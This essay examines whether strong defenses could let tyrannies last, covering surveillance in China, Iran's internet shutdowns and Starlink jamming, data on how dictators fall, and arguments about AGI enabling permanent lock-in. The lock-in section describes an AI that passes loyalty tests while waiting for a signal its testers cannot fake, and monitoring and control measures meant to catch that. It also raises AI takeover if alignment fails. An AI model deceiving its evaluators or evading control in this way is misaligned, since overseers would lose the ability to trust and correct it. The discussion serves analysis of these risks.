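Two other findings bear on Buterin's worry. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks, which modestly supports the idea that the technology saves attention. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years and became about three times as likely to start exporting. So when one government buys technology that protects its rulers, it may make better technology available to other governments.

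In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties that received digital surveillance systems at different times. After receiving them, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. A ruler who can't identify his enemies has to keep most people fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. If he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. If this is right, surveillance also harms people who never protest, because they receive fewer public goods.

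The data in these studies end by 2020, before AI could read a person's messages or interpret most video, so the studies may understate what a police force can do today.

### How Iran switched off the internet

Iran has more recently shut down the internet nationwide, a blunter tool than facial recognition. Nearly all of the country's international internet traffic passes through gateways that the state controls, chiefly those of the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, measured two nationwide shutdowns in 2026 by counting the devices in Iran that answered scans from abroad. About 935,000 devices answered before the first shutdown.

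| Shutdown | Length | Main method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, fuel-price protests | about 6 days | withdrawing the routes that lead to Iranian networks | near-total blackout |
| September 2022, protests after Mahsa Amini's death | about 2 weeks | nightly cuts to mobile networks | about 100 hours offline in total |
| June 2025, war with Israel | about 2 weeks | filtering at the national gateway | international traffic down about 90% |
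| January 2026, nationwide protests | 8 to 25 January | discarding traffic at the gateway | visible devices down 98% |
| March to May 2026, war with the United States and Israel | 86 days | discarding traffic at the gateway | visible devices down about 99% |

Iran's internet shutdowns became harder to detect from outside. Networks announce to the rest of the internet which addresses they can deliver to. In 2019 Iran withdrew many of those announcements, so outside observers could see the gap. In 2026 it left most of them in place and discarded traffic at the gateway, so the country still looked connected to monitors that check only announcements.

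In January, the number of devices reachable from outside Iran fell almost simultaneously across separate companies, by 98.7 percent at the state telecom, 95.5 percent at commercial providers and 94.4 percent on mobile infrastructure. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka take this as a sign that one central operator cut the connections without needing each company's help. These counts are only a rough guide to what Iranians themselves could reach.

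An internet shutdown also costs a government money, since businesses and banks need the network. Iran has reduced that cost by building the National Information Network, a domestic system that can keep government and essential services running when the country is cut off. In January it initially disabled much of the domestic network and the landlines as well. Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) called this the closest the country had come to a total shutdown.

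In June 2025, millions of Iranians kept partial access to the outside world through tools such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user's traffic is going. In the first days of the January shutdown, most of those tools were useless, because a VPN can disguise traffic but still has to send it through the gateway.

When connections returned in late January, most users could open only approved services, including Google search, Gmail and ChatGPT. Traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level. Under a pilot program at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants for wider access had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the access. Aceto and colleagues point out that this builds surveillance into access. It also lets the government spare the businesses it needs while keeping everyone else offline.

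### What got through by satellite

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, avoids the gateway. A rooftop terminal connects directly to satellites about 550 kilometers up, which can pass the signal to a ground station in another country. Nobody knows how many terminals Iran has, but Newswav's *How Iran is 'jamming' Starlink satellites to stop horror of protest crackdown* gives a common figure of 50,000 and some estimates above 100,000. In the same article, the digital rights researcher Mahsa Alimardani says that almost everything that reached the outside world in the first days of the January blackout, apart from the government's own material, most likely came through Starlink.

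Iran's government tried to jam Starlink. The analyst Thomas Withington says in Supercluster, a space news site, that Iran probably interfered with GPS, because a terminal needs to know its position to connect to the satellites. Euronews (2026) reported that the government may also have used mobile jammers that broadcast noise on Starlink's frequencies.

Estimates of the damage vary. The Iranian internet rights group Filter.Watch found that terminals in some areas of Tehran lost up to 40 percent of their packets, the small pieces computers divide data into. A higher figure, 80 percent, spread widely. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces it to anonymous users whose reports reached Amir Rashidi, an expert on the Iranian internet at the human rights group Miaan. The figure may be right, but these reports are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

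A message can get through even when many of its packets are lost, because computers resend the missing ones. If each packet independently has a 40 percent chance of being lost, it takes about 1.7 attempts on average to deliver, and at 80 percent it takes five. Real connections perform worse than this simple calculation implies, so live video would probably fail long before a photograph or a short text did. But a photograph may be enough to get evidence of killings out of the country.

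Starlink made censorship harder for Iran's government. The government can disconnect ordinary users everywhere by changing settings at a gateway, but to block Starlink it has to bring jammers to each neighborhood and keep them running, because ground-based jammers only work over limited areas. Still, Starlink didn't restore the internet for most people. Iran has about 90 million inhabitants, so even 100,000 terminals would be one for every 900 people. That is enough to inform the outside world and let some groups coordinate, but far too few to organize a national protest online.

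Users also took serious risks. Owning a terminal can bring six months to two years in prison, and Euronews gives a maximum of ten years for importing more than ten terminals. Kanchwala's *Iran Calls Starlink A 'Tool Of War'* cites an Al Jazeera report that the death penalty is possible if a court links the offense to espionage or national security. Iranian officials say they can detect terminals. They have a reason to exaggerate, but a terminal transmits radio signals and needs a clear view of the sky, so it is harder to hide than an app.

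Iranian police said in the summer of 2026 that they had seized 997 Starlink devices and detained 163 people in four months, according to TRT Haber's *İran polisi*, from Turkey's public broadcaster. At that rate they would need almost 17 years to collect 50,000 terminals, even if no more were smuggled in. The police count may leave out seizures by other agencies. In November the Intelligence Ministry said it had seized 70 devices and arrested nine people it called separatist terrorists, according to Press TV's *Iran dismantles terrorist cells in Kordestan, seizes 70 Starlink devices* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, and its report gives only the government's side. But the police don't need to find most terminals if fear of prison persuades people to stop using them.

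A government can also use the terminals it seizes. Naharnet's *Iran calls seized Starlink devices 'spoils of war'* (2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the Iranian military used Starlink after American forces disrupted its other communications. A Foreign Ministry spokesman neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that whoever captures such spoils may decide how to use them. If the Post is right, a device that activists had used to get around their government also helped that government's army withstand a foreign attack. SpaceX could in principle cut off captured terminals, but it would first have to identify them.

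## How have tyrannies ended, and which of those endings would strong defenses prevent?

Most dictators who lost power against their will after the Second World War lost it to their own colleagues, and foreign armies removed only about one in twenty. This weakens the case against strong defenses, which rests on the assumption that oppressive governments usually fall to the kind of force that strong defenses would stop. The assumption is more plausible for the most murderous tyrannies than for average ones, and for defenses that protect a ruler from his own people.

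### How dictators have lost power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

| How the leader fell | Number | Share | Shield that might have prevented it |
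|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | one that works against the ruler's own officials |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | one that works against crowds |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% | one that works against crowds |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | bodyguards and surveillance |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | one that works against foreign states |

A perfect defense against foreign states would have prevented 16 of these exits, and one against everyone inside the country would have prevented the other 287, or 95 percent. But real technologies work better against some domestic opponents than others. Facial recognition that keeps crowds off the streets could have helped the 62 leaders who fell to public pressure, a fifth of the total. It does much less against a defense minister, who can remove a leader without a crowd.

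The 5 percent figure for foreign intervention comes from a period when many dictators were already fairly safe from invasion. An invasion of the Soviet Union or China, for example, was very unlikely once they had nuclear weapons. So the figure shows that even stronger external defenses would have changed little in this period, but not that such defenses never mattered.

Coups also became less common. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, found that almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s lost it to a military coup. In the decade to 2012, fewer than 10 percent did, while the share who fell amid revolts had tripled since the end of the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent. These shares are lower than Svolik's partly because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also count leaders who died in office or left through elections. They attribute the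 decline in coups to the disappearance of most military governments and to Western countries suspending aid after coups. Soldiers have since seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, so the decline may not last.

### Losing a dictator and losing a dictatorship

When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) separates such changes of leader from changes of regime. It defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy, and it identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010.

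Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Many regimes also end without violence. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book on how dictatorships work, reports that about a third of autocracies end with a coup and about a quarter with an election. Svolik's table leaves out elections.

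Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 percent of the revolts that toppled a leader between 1950 and 2012, but only 10 percent of successful coups.

We can combine these rates with Svolik's counts to estimate roughly how many democracies each type of defense would prevent. If a tenth of his 205 coups led to democracy, that makes about 20. If 45 percent of the 32 uprisings did, that adds 14, and the leaders who stepped down under pressure to democratize add 30 more. Even if a fifth of the 16 foreign interventions produced democracies, they would add only 3. Public pressure would then account for 44 of the 67 democracies, or about two-thirds, although it caused only a fifth of the exits.

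The two sources define their categories a little differently, and the calculation ignores assassinations and peaceful exits, but the difference is still large enough to matter. Defenses that work only against foreign attack would block few routes to freedom by either count. Domestic defenses that work only against crowds would leave most dictators vulnerable to their colleagues, but would block most of the routes that led to democracy.

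### Invasion

Foreign armies have ended few tyrannies, but those few include some of the most murderous governments of the twentieth century. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945. Vietnamese troops took Phnom Penh in January 1979 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, who were still carrying out mass killings. That April, Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles took Kampala from Idi Amin, whose government had murdered at least 100,000 people.

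An external shield would have kept all three governments in power for longer. If Cambodia had been twice as hard to invade, hundreds of thousands more people might have died. A count that gives the Khmer Rouge the same weight as a corrupt junta therefore makes external shields look safer than they are.

But all three governments had attacked their neighbors before their neighbors removed them. Most of the roughly six million Jews the Nazis murdered lived outside Germany's prewar borders, mainly in Poland and the Soviet Union. If those countries had been as hard to conquer as Switzerland, the Nazis might have ruled Germany for longer, but they couldn't have reached most of their victims.

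Outside force has also kept tyrannies in power. Soviet tanks crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and ended a liberal reform program in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Both countries would have been freer, and probably much sooner, if they could have kept the tanks out. Svolik's table has no row for dictatorships that foreign armies rescued or installed, so we can't use it to judge whether stronger borders would have shortened or prolonged dictatorship overall.

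The aftermath of an invasion is often disappointing. West Germany became a stable democracy, but East Germany became another dictatorship, which lasted forty years. Vietnam ended the mass killing in Cambodia but installed a one-party government, and fighting with the remaining Khmer Rouge continued into the 1990s. Uganda held a disputed election in 1980 and then fell into civil war.

The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 foreign-imposed regime changes of the twentieth century in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013). They found that sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough to produce democracy. Democracy emerged mainly in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. West Germany, unlike Cambodia, fits this description well.

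Geddes and colleagues found a similar pattern. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to coercion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Their coercion category combines invasions with coups, insurgencies and uprisings, so the first figure is not an estimate for invasions alone. They also note that they did not control for other differences between the countries. This matters because countries whose dictators will negotiate probably differ from those whose dictators only an army can remove.

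### The war on Iran

Iran's government faced a popular revolt and a foreign attack within two months in 2026. It survived the nationwide protests of January, helped by an internet blackout. On February 28, at the start of the war, American and Israeli airstrikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989.

A week later, Khamenei's son Mojtaba was the regime's new leader. By early June he had issued a dozen written messages that kept to his father's confrontational ideology, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. In July, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that he did not appear at the main funeral ceremonies for his father or even send a written message. In August, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) cited Israeli officials who said that he was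 badly wounded.

It is unclear how much power he has. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who have made the decisions since his father's death. Former Iranian and Israeli intelligence officials told Perry that the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the Islamic Republic, may now dominate. In *Islamic Republic 3.0*, Stephen N R also thinks the war made the system more militarized and the Guards stronger.

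At the start of December 2026, nine months after the first strikes, the Islamic Republic was still in power. President Trump said that the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of leaders, and he called the third set "very rational" and "not radicalized". However, *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi and Myre, 2026) reported that the regime had dug in and taken an even harder line.

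Iran's external defenses failed about as badly as they could have, but the regime survived. It may have come out weaker. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, argues that the regime's survival does not settle whether it gained strength or legitimacy. Iran arguably also has a different regime now. By Geddes and colleagues' definition, if the generals rather than the clerics now choose the leaders, one autocracy has replaced another. In either case, Iranians have not become freer so far.

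The war is a poor test of ground invasion, which ended the Nazi, Khmer Rouge and Amin governments, but it is better evidence about killing leaders from the air. In a similar case, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Freddy Guevara warns in *How Maduro's Dictatorship Plans to Survive* that Maduro's successors care more about keeping the regime alive than about democratic reform.

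### Coups

The officials who could carry out a coup usually run the army, the police and the surveillance system. Better equipment therefore strengthens a ruler's possible rivals as well as the ruler. For example, a camera network gives a ruler little protection from the interior minister who runs it.

Svolik traces coups to a dictator's promise to share power with his allies, whose only protection if he cheats is the threat to replace him. Medieval kings had the same problem with their barons, and Svolik calls allies' attempts to replace a dictator "allies' rebellions", after the right of rebellion that Magna Carta gave the barons.

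The threat of a coup is imperfect because plotters can't be sure that it will succeed. Allies may therefore tolerate a series of small power grabs until the ruler is so strong that they can no longer remove him, as happened with Stalin. Svolik notes that a stroke ended Stalin's rule, a foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's and an uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's.

If a ruler could read all his officials' messages himself, without relying on a security chief to pass them on, he could catch plotters earlier, and more dictators might become as secure as Stalin. This would close the route by which two-thirds of the leaders in Svolik's table fell. Foreign intervention would then be one of the few routes left, so closing it as well would matter much more than we would guess from the 5 percent. A ruler with both this surveillance and strong defenses is therefore more dangerous than we would expect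 from looking at each separately.

### Mass revolt

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) analyzes 628 mass campaigns since 1900 that sought to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. Among the 565 that had ended by 2019, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded, meaning that they achieved their goal within a year of their peak.

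The success rates of both nonviolent and violent campaigns have dropped sharply. In the 1990s, 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but fewer than 34 percent have since 2010. Only 8 percent of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 percent of movements demanding democracy have failed over the same period.

The older evidence that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones is partly in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed the influential book in which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made that argument. They found misreported results, and estimates that changed with modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they don't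 claim that nonviolence backfires. People may choose peaceful methods where they already have a good chance of success, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. This criticism doesn't explain why both kinds of campaign now fail more often.

Chenoweth accepts that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but thinks that changes in the movements matter more to the decline. Average peak participation in a campaign fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes, which are harder for a government to wait out. If better repression were the main cause instead, it would mean that internal shields are already working.

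These explanations are hard to separate because good surveillance would make movements smaller, as Beraja and colleagues' findings on facial recognition in China suggest. If a government scared half the participants into staying at home, the movement would appear in Chenoweth's data as one with poor turnout.

Large crowds matter mainly because they divide the government. Large, varied crowds are more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbors, and business owners or officials may also decide that the ruler is finished. According to *Why do some Gen Z protests succeed and others fail* (2025), protests succeeded where governments were divided or vulnerable, as in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar, and failed where the security forces stayed united and repressive, as in Iran. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) adds that such movements often have no leaders, which helps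 them spread but makes it harder to bargain over what comes next. Nepal was an electoral democracy before its uprising, so its success is weak evidence about how to remove a tyrant.

### Economic failure and loss of belief

Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, put his country through nearly a decade of austerity and severe shortages. In December 1989 he called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to break up the crowd. As protests spread, the army stopped using force against the population. Within days, soldiers arrested him and, after a summary trial, shot him.

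A missile shield wouldn't have helped Ceaușescu, since no foreign state attacked him. Surveillance might have helped him stop the first protests, but it couldn't have ended the shortages or made soldiers willing to shoot for him. An economic crisis seldom removes a ruler by itself. It makes crowds angrier and leaves less money to keep officers loyal, so a ruler who can still control both groups may survive it.

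Crises also don't reliably make countries free. In an influential study, the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his coauthors concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that the study counted only transitions to democracy, so it missed every case in which one autocracy replaced another. The narrower finding, that crises did not raise the odds of democracy, is still evidence against the hope that a well-defended tyranny will decay into something better.

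East Germany shows that surveillance can do little to protect a regime once the people in charge lose confidence. The Stasi had a huge staff and knew a great deal about the opposition. But on October 9, 1989, some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. The Soviet Union was no longer willing to send tanks, thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary, and few officials still believed that the system had a future.

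A national firewall gives a tyranny some protection, because hiding how people live elsewhere can slow the loss of belief in the regime. Censorship works better on ordinary citizens than on senior officials, who need accurate information to govern. A ruler who could use armed machines instead of soldiers would have less reason to care what anyone believed.

### Succession and the sight of freer neighbors

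In "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that totalitarian states are most vulnerable when their leaders die. By totalitarian he means regimes that try to control nearly every part of life, which are much rarer than dictatorships in general. After Stalin died, his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin's terror and released huge numbers of prisoners. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers sell crops for themselves and opened the country to foreign trade. The ruling parties of both countries stayed in power, but life under them became much less terrible.

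Caplan argues that successors lose their zeal partly because they can see that freer countries do better. A regime could try to raise future leaders in ignorance of the outside world, but it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. In excerpts posted on Econlib (2005), he calls this the totalitarian dilemma, since the regime's long-term survival depends on succession, but competition forces it to expose possible successors to "demoralizing outside influences". He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and that the main political danger is movement toward world government, which would leave no freer country to look at. On Econlib (2008), he recalled giving a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits that the number involves a lot of guesswork.

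Strong external defenses affect this argument in two opposite ways. They make it harder for a totalitarian state to conquer its neighbors, so freer countries survive as examples. But they also reduce the main danger of falling behind, which is that a stronger rival might attack. A regime that no one can invade can survive being poor and ignorant, so it can keep its future leaders away from foreign influences. North Korea has done something like this. It has nuclear weapons and a very poor population, and the third generation of the Kim family now rules it. Kim Jong Un did go to school in Switzerland, but that didn't make him a liberal.

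For ordinary dictatorships, a leader's death is less promising than Caplan's examples suggest. *When Dictators Die* (2016) noted that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older and in declining health, but predicted that the systems they had built would mostly outlast them. The smooth replacement of Khamenei during a war fits that prediction. Both views can be right, because a regime can survive its founder's death and become milder.

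Missiles and cameras can't stop a ruler from dying of old age, but medicine might. Since 1950, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Caplan thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had made himself immortal.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He used data on past rulers to estimate how age changes a dictator's chance of losing power in a given year, and then modeled what would happen if rulers didn't age. They stayed in power about four years longer on average, an increase of a third over the usual reign of around 12 years. Colleagues or subjects remove most dictators before old age matters, and new dictators are especially vulnerable.

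In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *Against immortality*, one participant objected that the average dictator isn't the one to worry about. If 2 percent of unaging dictators held on for 1,000 years and the rest still averaged 12, the average reign would be about 32 years, but most of the dictators in power at any given moment would be from that 2 percent. A model fitted to past rulers could easily fail to reveal such a group, since every past ruler was going to die within a few decades anyway. Sandberg's estimate is also based on the past risk of coups and revolts, which better internal shields would lower.

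## Could a well-defended tyranny last indefinitely?

A well-defended tyranny might last indefinitely if machines could do the work of the soldiers, police and officials every ruler has so far depended on. Neither strong borders nor a cure for aging would be enough on its own, because a ruler's colleagues could still remove him. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that a regime could overcome foreign attack, aging and threats from within.

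They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. With AGI, they think an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argue only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. The methods could preserve a liberal constitution as well as a dictatorship.

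### Storing a ruler's goals

A dead ruler's written orders don't cover cases he never imagined. Finnveden and his coauthors think a regime could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had studied the founders in great detail. Whenever a difficult case came up, the regime would start a fresh copy and ask it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

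Computer memory decays, but a regime can correct errors by comparing copies. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. The error rate falls exponentially as the regime adds copies. If it keeps them on different continents and replaces any that fail, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

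This is one of the stronger parts of the argument, since error correction is a mature technology. But preserving a goal doesn't ensure that anyone will carry it out.

### Replacing the people who obey

Insiders removed most of the dictators in Svolik's count, and Ceaușescu fell after his army stopped shooting at protesters. Finnveden and colleagues argue that loyal AI systems would protect a ruler from both threats. If AI systems commanded the army, ran the police and gathered intelligence, the ruler would not depend on human supporters who could carry out a coup or stand aside while others did. Protesters would then have to defeat the security forces.

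Strikes would matter less too. If machines also produced food and electricity, people couldn't hurt the regime by refusing to work. Taxpayers and soldiers have sometimes won rights because governments needed them, and they would lose that leverage.

A regime could also use machines to watch people. Finnveden and colleagues consider giving every person a full-time AI guard, though they think a regime could probably manage with much less. In 2022, renting eight chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year. They report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At that rate, the annual cost per person would fall to between about $290 and $14,600 after ten years. The estimate assumes that somebody can write software that uses the chips as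 well as a brain does, but it suggests that a lack of staff would limit a future regime much less than it limited the Stasi, which had one employee for every 180 people.

All this depends on solving alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. Finnveden and colleagues concede that the problem was unsolved when they wrote. They think a dominant regime would face an easier version because human-level AI would be enough. The regime could also ban competing systems, which would let it use slow, expensive methods.

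Even a loyal AI might change its goals as it learned about the world. To prevent this, a regime could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. It could also simulate a crisis to see which systems stayed loyal. But an AI might pass every such test while waiting for a signal that its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. To address this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever something unprecedented happens, and tools for inspecting the AI's internal computations. As a last resort, they suggest, a regime could forbid philosophical inquiry that might change its systems' minds.

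Several copies could also vote on important decisions, but voting, like error correction, works only when the copies fail independently. If five copies share a flaw, five votes are no safer than one. An intruder who finds the flaw might turn a whole army at once, whereas a plotter in a human army has to win over many officers separately. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need.

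A ruler would also have to trust the engineers who build the system, because they could make it loyal to themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin getting around the problem of trust by uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But each copy might want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one person could come into conflict because human goals are partly selfish, and they expect purpose-built AI to be more dependable.

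They are less sure about loyalty and drift than about storage or defense, though they know of no credible objection to total stability. Failing to secure loyalty or prevent drift would not necessarily free anyone. They think that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, the likely result is rule by machines that no human controls.

### Would one defended state be enough?

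The last step of the argument concerns outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues add the demanding condition that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The institution could then stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping into space.

Natural disasters would be a small problem by comparison. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. A regime that faced only this risk would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. Machines with their own power supply could also survive without crops or sunlight.

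No tyranny has come close to meeting the condition. 80,000 Hours also thinks that a totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world before it could entrench itself permanently. It roughly estimates the chance of this happening over the next century or so at below 1 percent. That estimate includes a guess that a dictator who tried, with the necessary technology available, would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding.

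A tyranny with strong defenses might not need to dominate the world to last indefinitely. MacAskill argues that a single country could use AGI to lock in its institutions, and that these could last indefinitely if the country either became the dominant world power or kept a stable share of global power. A country that nobody can invade has a better chance of keeping its share, at least of territory.

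A well-defended tyranny could still fall behind economically. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a reader describes an argument that if economies grow faster as they get larger, an actor that starts with more than half of the world's resources and doesn't trade would produce an ever larger share of world output.

By the same argument, an isolated tyranny with less than half of world output would fall further behind. Suppose it has 40 percent and grows at 4 percent a year, while the other countries trade freely, have 60 percent and grow at 6 percent. If each growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, the tyranny's share falls to 31 percent after ten years and 14 percent after fifteen, when the rest of the world has six times its output. If both sides can spend the same fraction of their output on war, a 3:1 advantage for the defender would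 still protect the tyranny in year ten, but not in year fifteen. No economy could accelerate like this for long, so the example only illustrates how quickly a fixed defensive advantage might become inadequate.

A regime that suppresses new ideas to keep its AI loyal would make this worse. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years because it could stagnate. A dominant institution can survive stagnation, but a state with rivals may not. The Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan isolated for over two centuries, and its weapons fell far behind. An American fleet arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later.

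Rivals might also get ahead by leaving the planet. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a hostile AI that escapes into space and gathers enough resources to build a giant laser, while the defenders' AI stays on Earth because their institutions have no mandate to expand. A commenter replied that defenders on Earth could wreck such a huge structure with a projectile that takes far fewer resources to build. Even if that is right, it protects the defenders only until the rival has far more energy than Earth can supply.

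### Could rulers hold star systems forever?

MacAskill argues more broadly that lasting defense dominance would end political change by conquest, so whatever division of territory existed at the time could persist. He thinks this could plausibly happen through space settlement. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets one first can keep it indefinitely, give it away or trade it.

The rule for dividing up the stars would therefore matter a great deal. "Finders keepers" would favor whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favor the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up research. He estimates that the Sun puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A tyranny that was rich when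 the stars were divided up might get a permanent share, and so might a democracy.

The best argument that space favors defenders is about galaxies, though, not star systems. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, in which each side controls the energy of its whole galaxy. Millidge, an AI researcher who says he is not a physicist, considers three kinds of attack:

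- **Lasers** give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. Breaking Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so a combined beam of 10³⁵ watts could do it in about a thousandth of a second. But the attackers would be aiming at where a target was millions of years ago, and could miss anything that had moved unpredictably.
- **Projectiles** at close to light speed can steer toward a moving target. But the defenders can see them coming and need only push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.
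- **Invasion ships** have to slow down when they arrive. Their engines would be visible for thousands of years, and they would face an enemy with all its factories nearby.

The defenders owe most of this advantage to distance, and they would have much less of it against a neighboring star.

| | Attack from Andromeda | Attack from a star 4 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attackers' information when a laser hits | 5 million years | 8 years |
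| Longest possible warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | about 280,000 years | about 5 months |

Millidge accepts this. He says attack and defense are "much more finely balanced" between neighboring systems, with only a small advantage left for defense. Wiblin, in *War in space*, concludes from Millidge's analysis that the universe would probably become a stable patchwork, in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. This may be right for galaxies, but MacAskill's argument depends on individual star systems being easy to hold, and Millidge's analysis supports that claim much less strongly.

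The safest defense would also make it harder for a tyrant to keep control. Millidge recommends abandoning planets and other fixed sites for billions of habitats on random, shifting orbits. A ruler who spread his subjects across a galaxy this way would wait thousands of years for news of a revolt on the far side. He would need a loyal AI in every habitat, so easy defense would help him only if he had already found a way to prevent drift.

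### The case that space favors attackers

Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that destruction has always been more powerful than defense. Countries took centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He expects the gap to widen as technology improves. His main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so no one could see it coming or stop it. He also worries about self-replicating machines that could hunt down settlements across a galaxy.

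On this view, settling more stars would increase the danger because each settlement might start the catastrophe. Suppose each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of doing so. With 100 million independent settlements, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent per century. At that rate, a civilization would have an even chance of surviving about 700 years.

By the time he wrote *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone had come to lean toward the view that territory in space is easy to defend, but he still thinks some galaxy-ending threats have no defense. His estimate of the chance that such threats are real varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent. Physicists don't know whether anyone could trigger one of them, vacuum decay.

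If Stone is right, a tyranny wouldn't last forever, but whatever ended it would also kill its subjects. The threat might also help a tyrant gain power. Stone's proposed remedies include a superintelligent authority that watches activity across the whole galaxy, which he admits sounds very authoritarian.

Near Earth, attackers may already have an advantage. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better weapons, more maneuverable spacecraft and better tracking help attackers in space and make conflict more likely. The argument is about today's military competition, not wars between stars, but settlers would have to start near Earth. Whoever won a fight there might decide the first allocation before anyone had a star system to defend.

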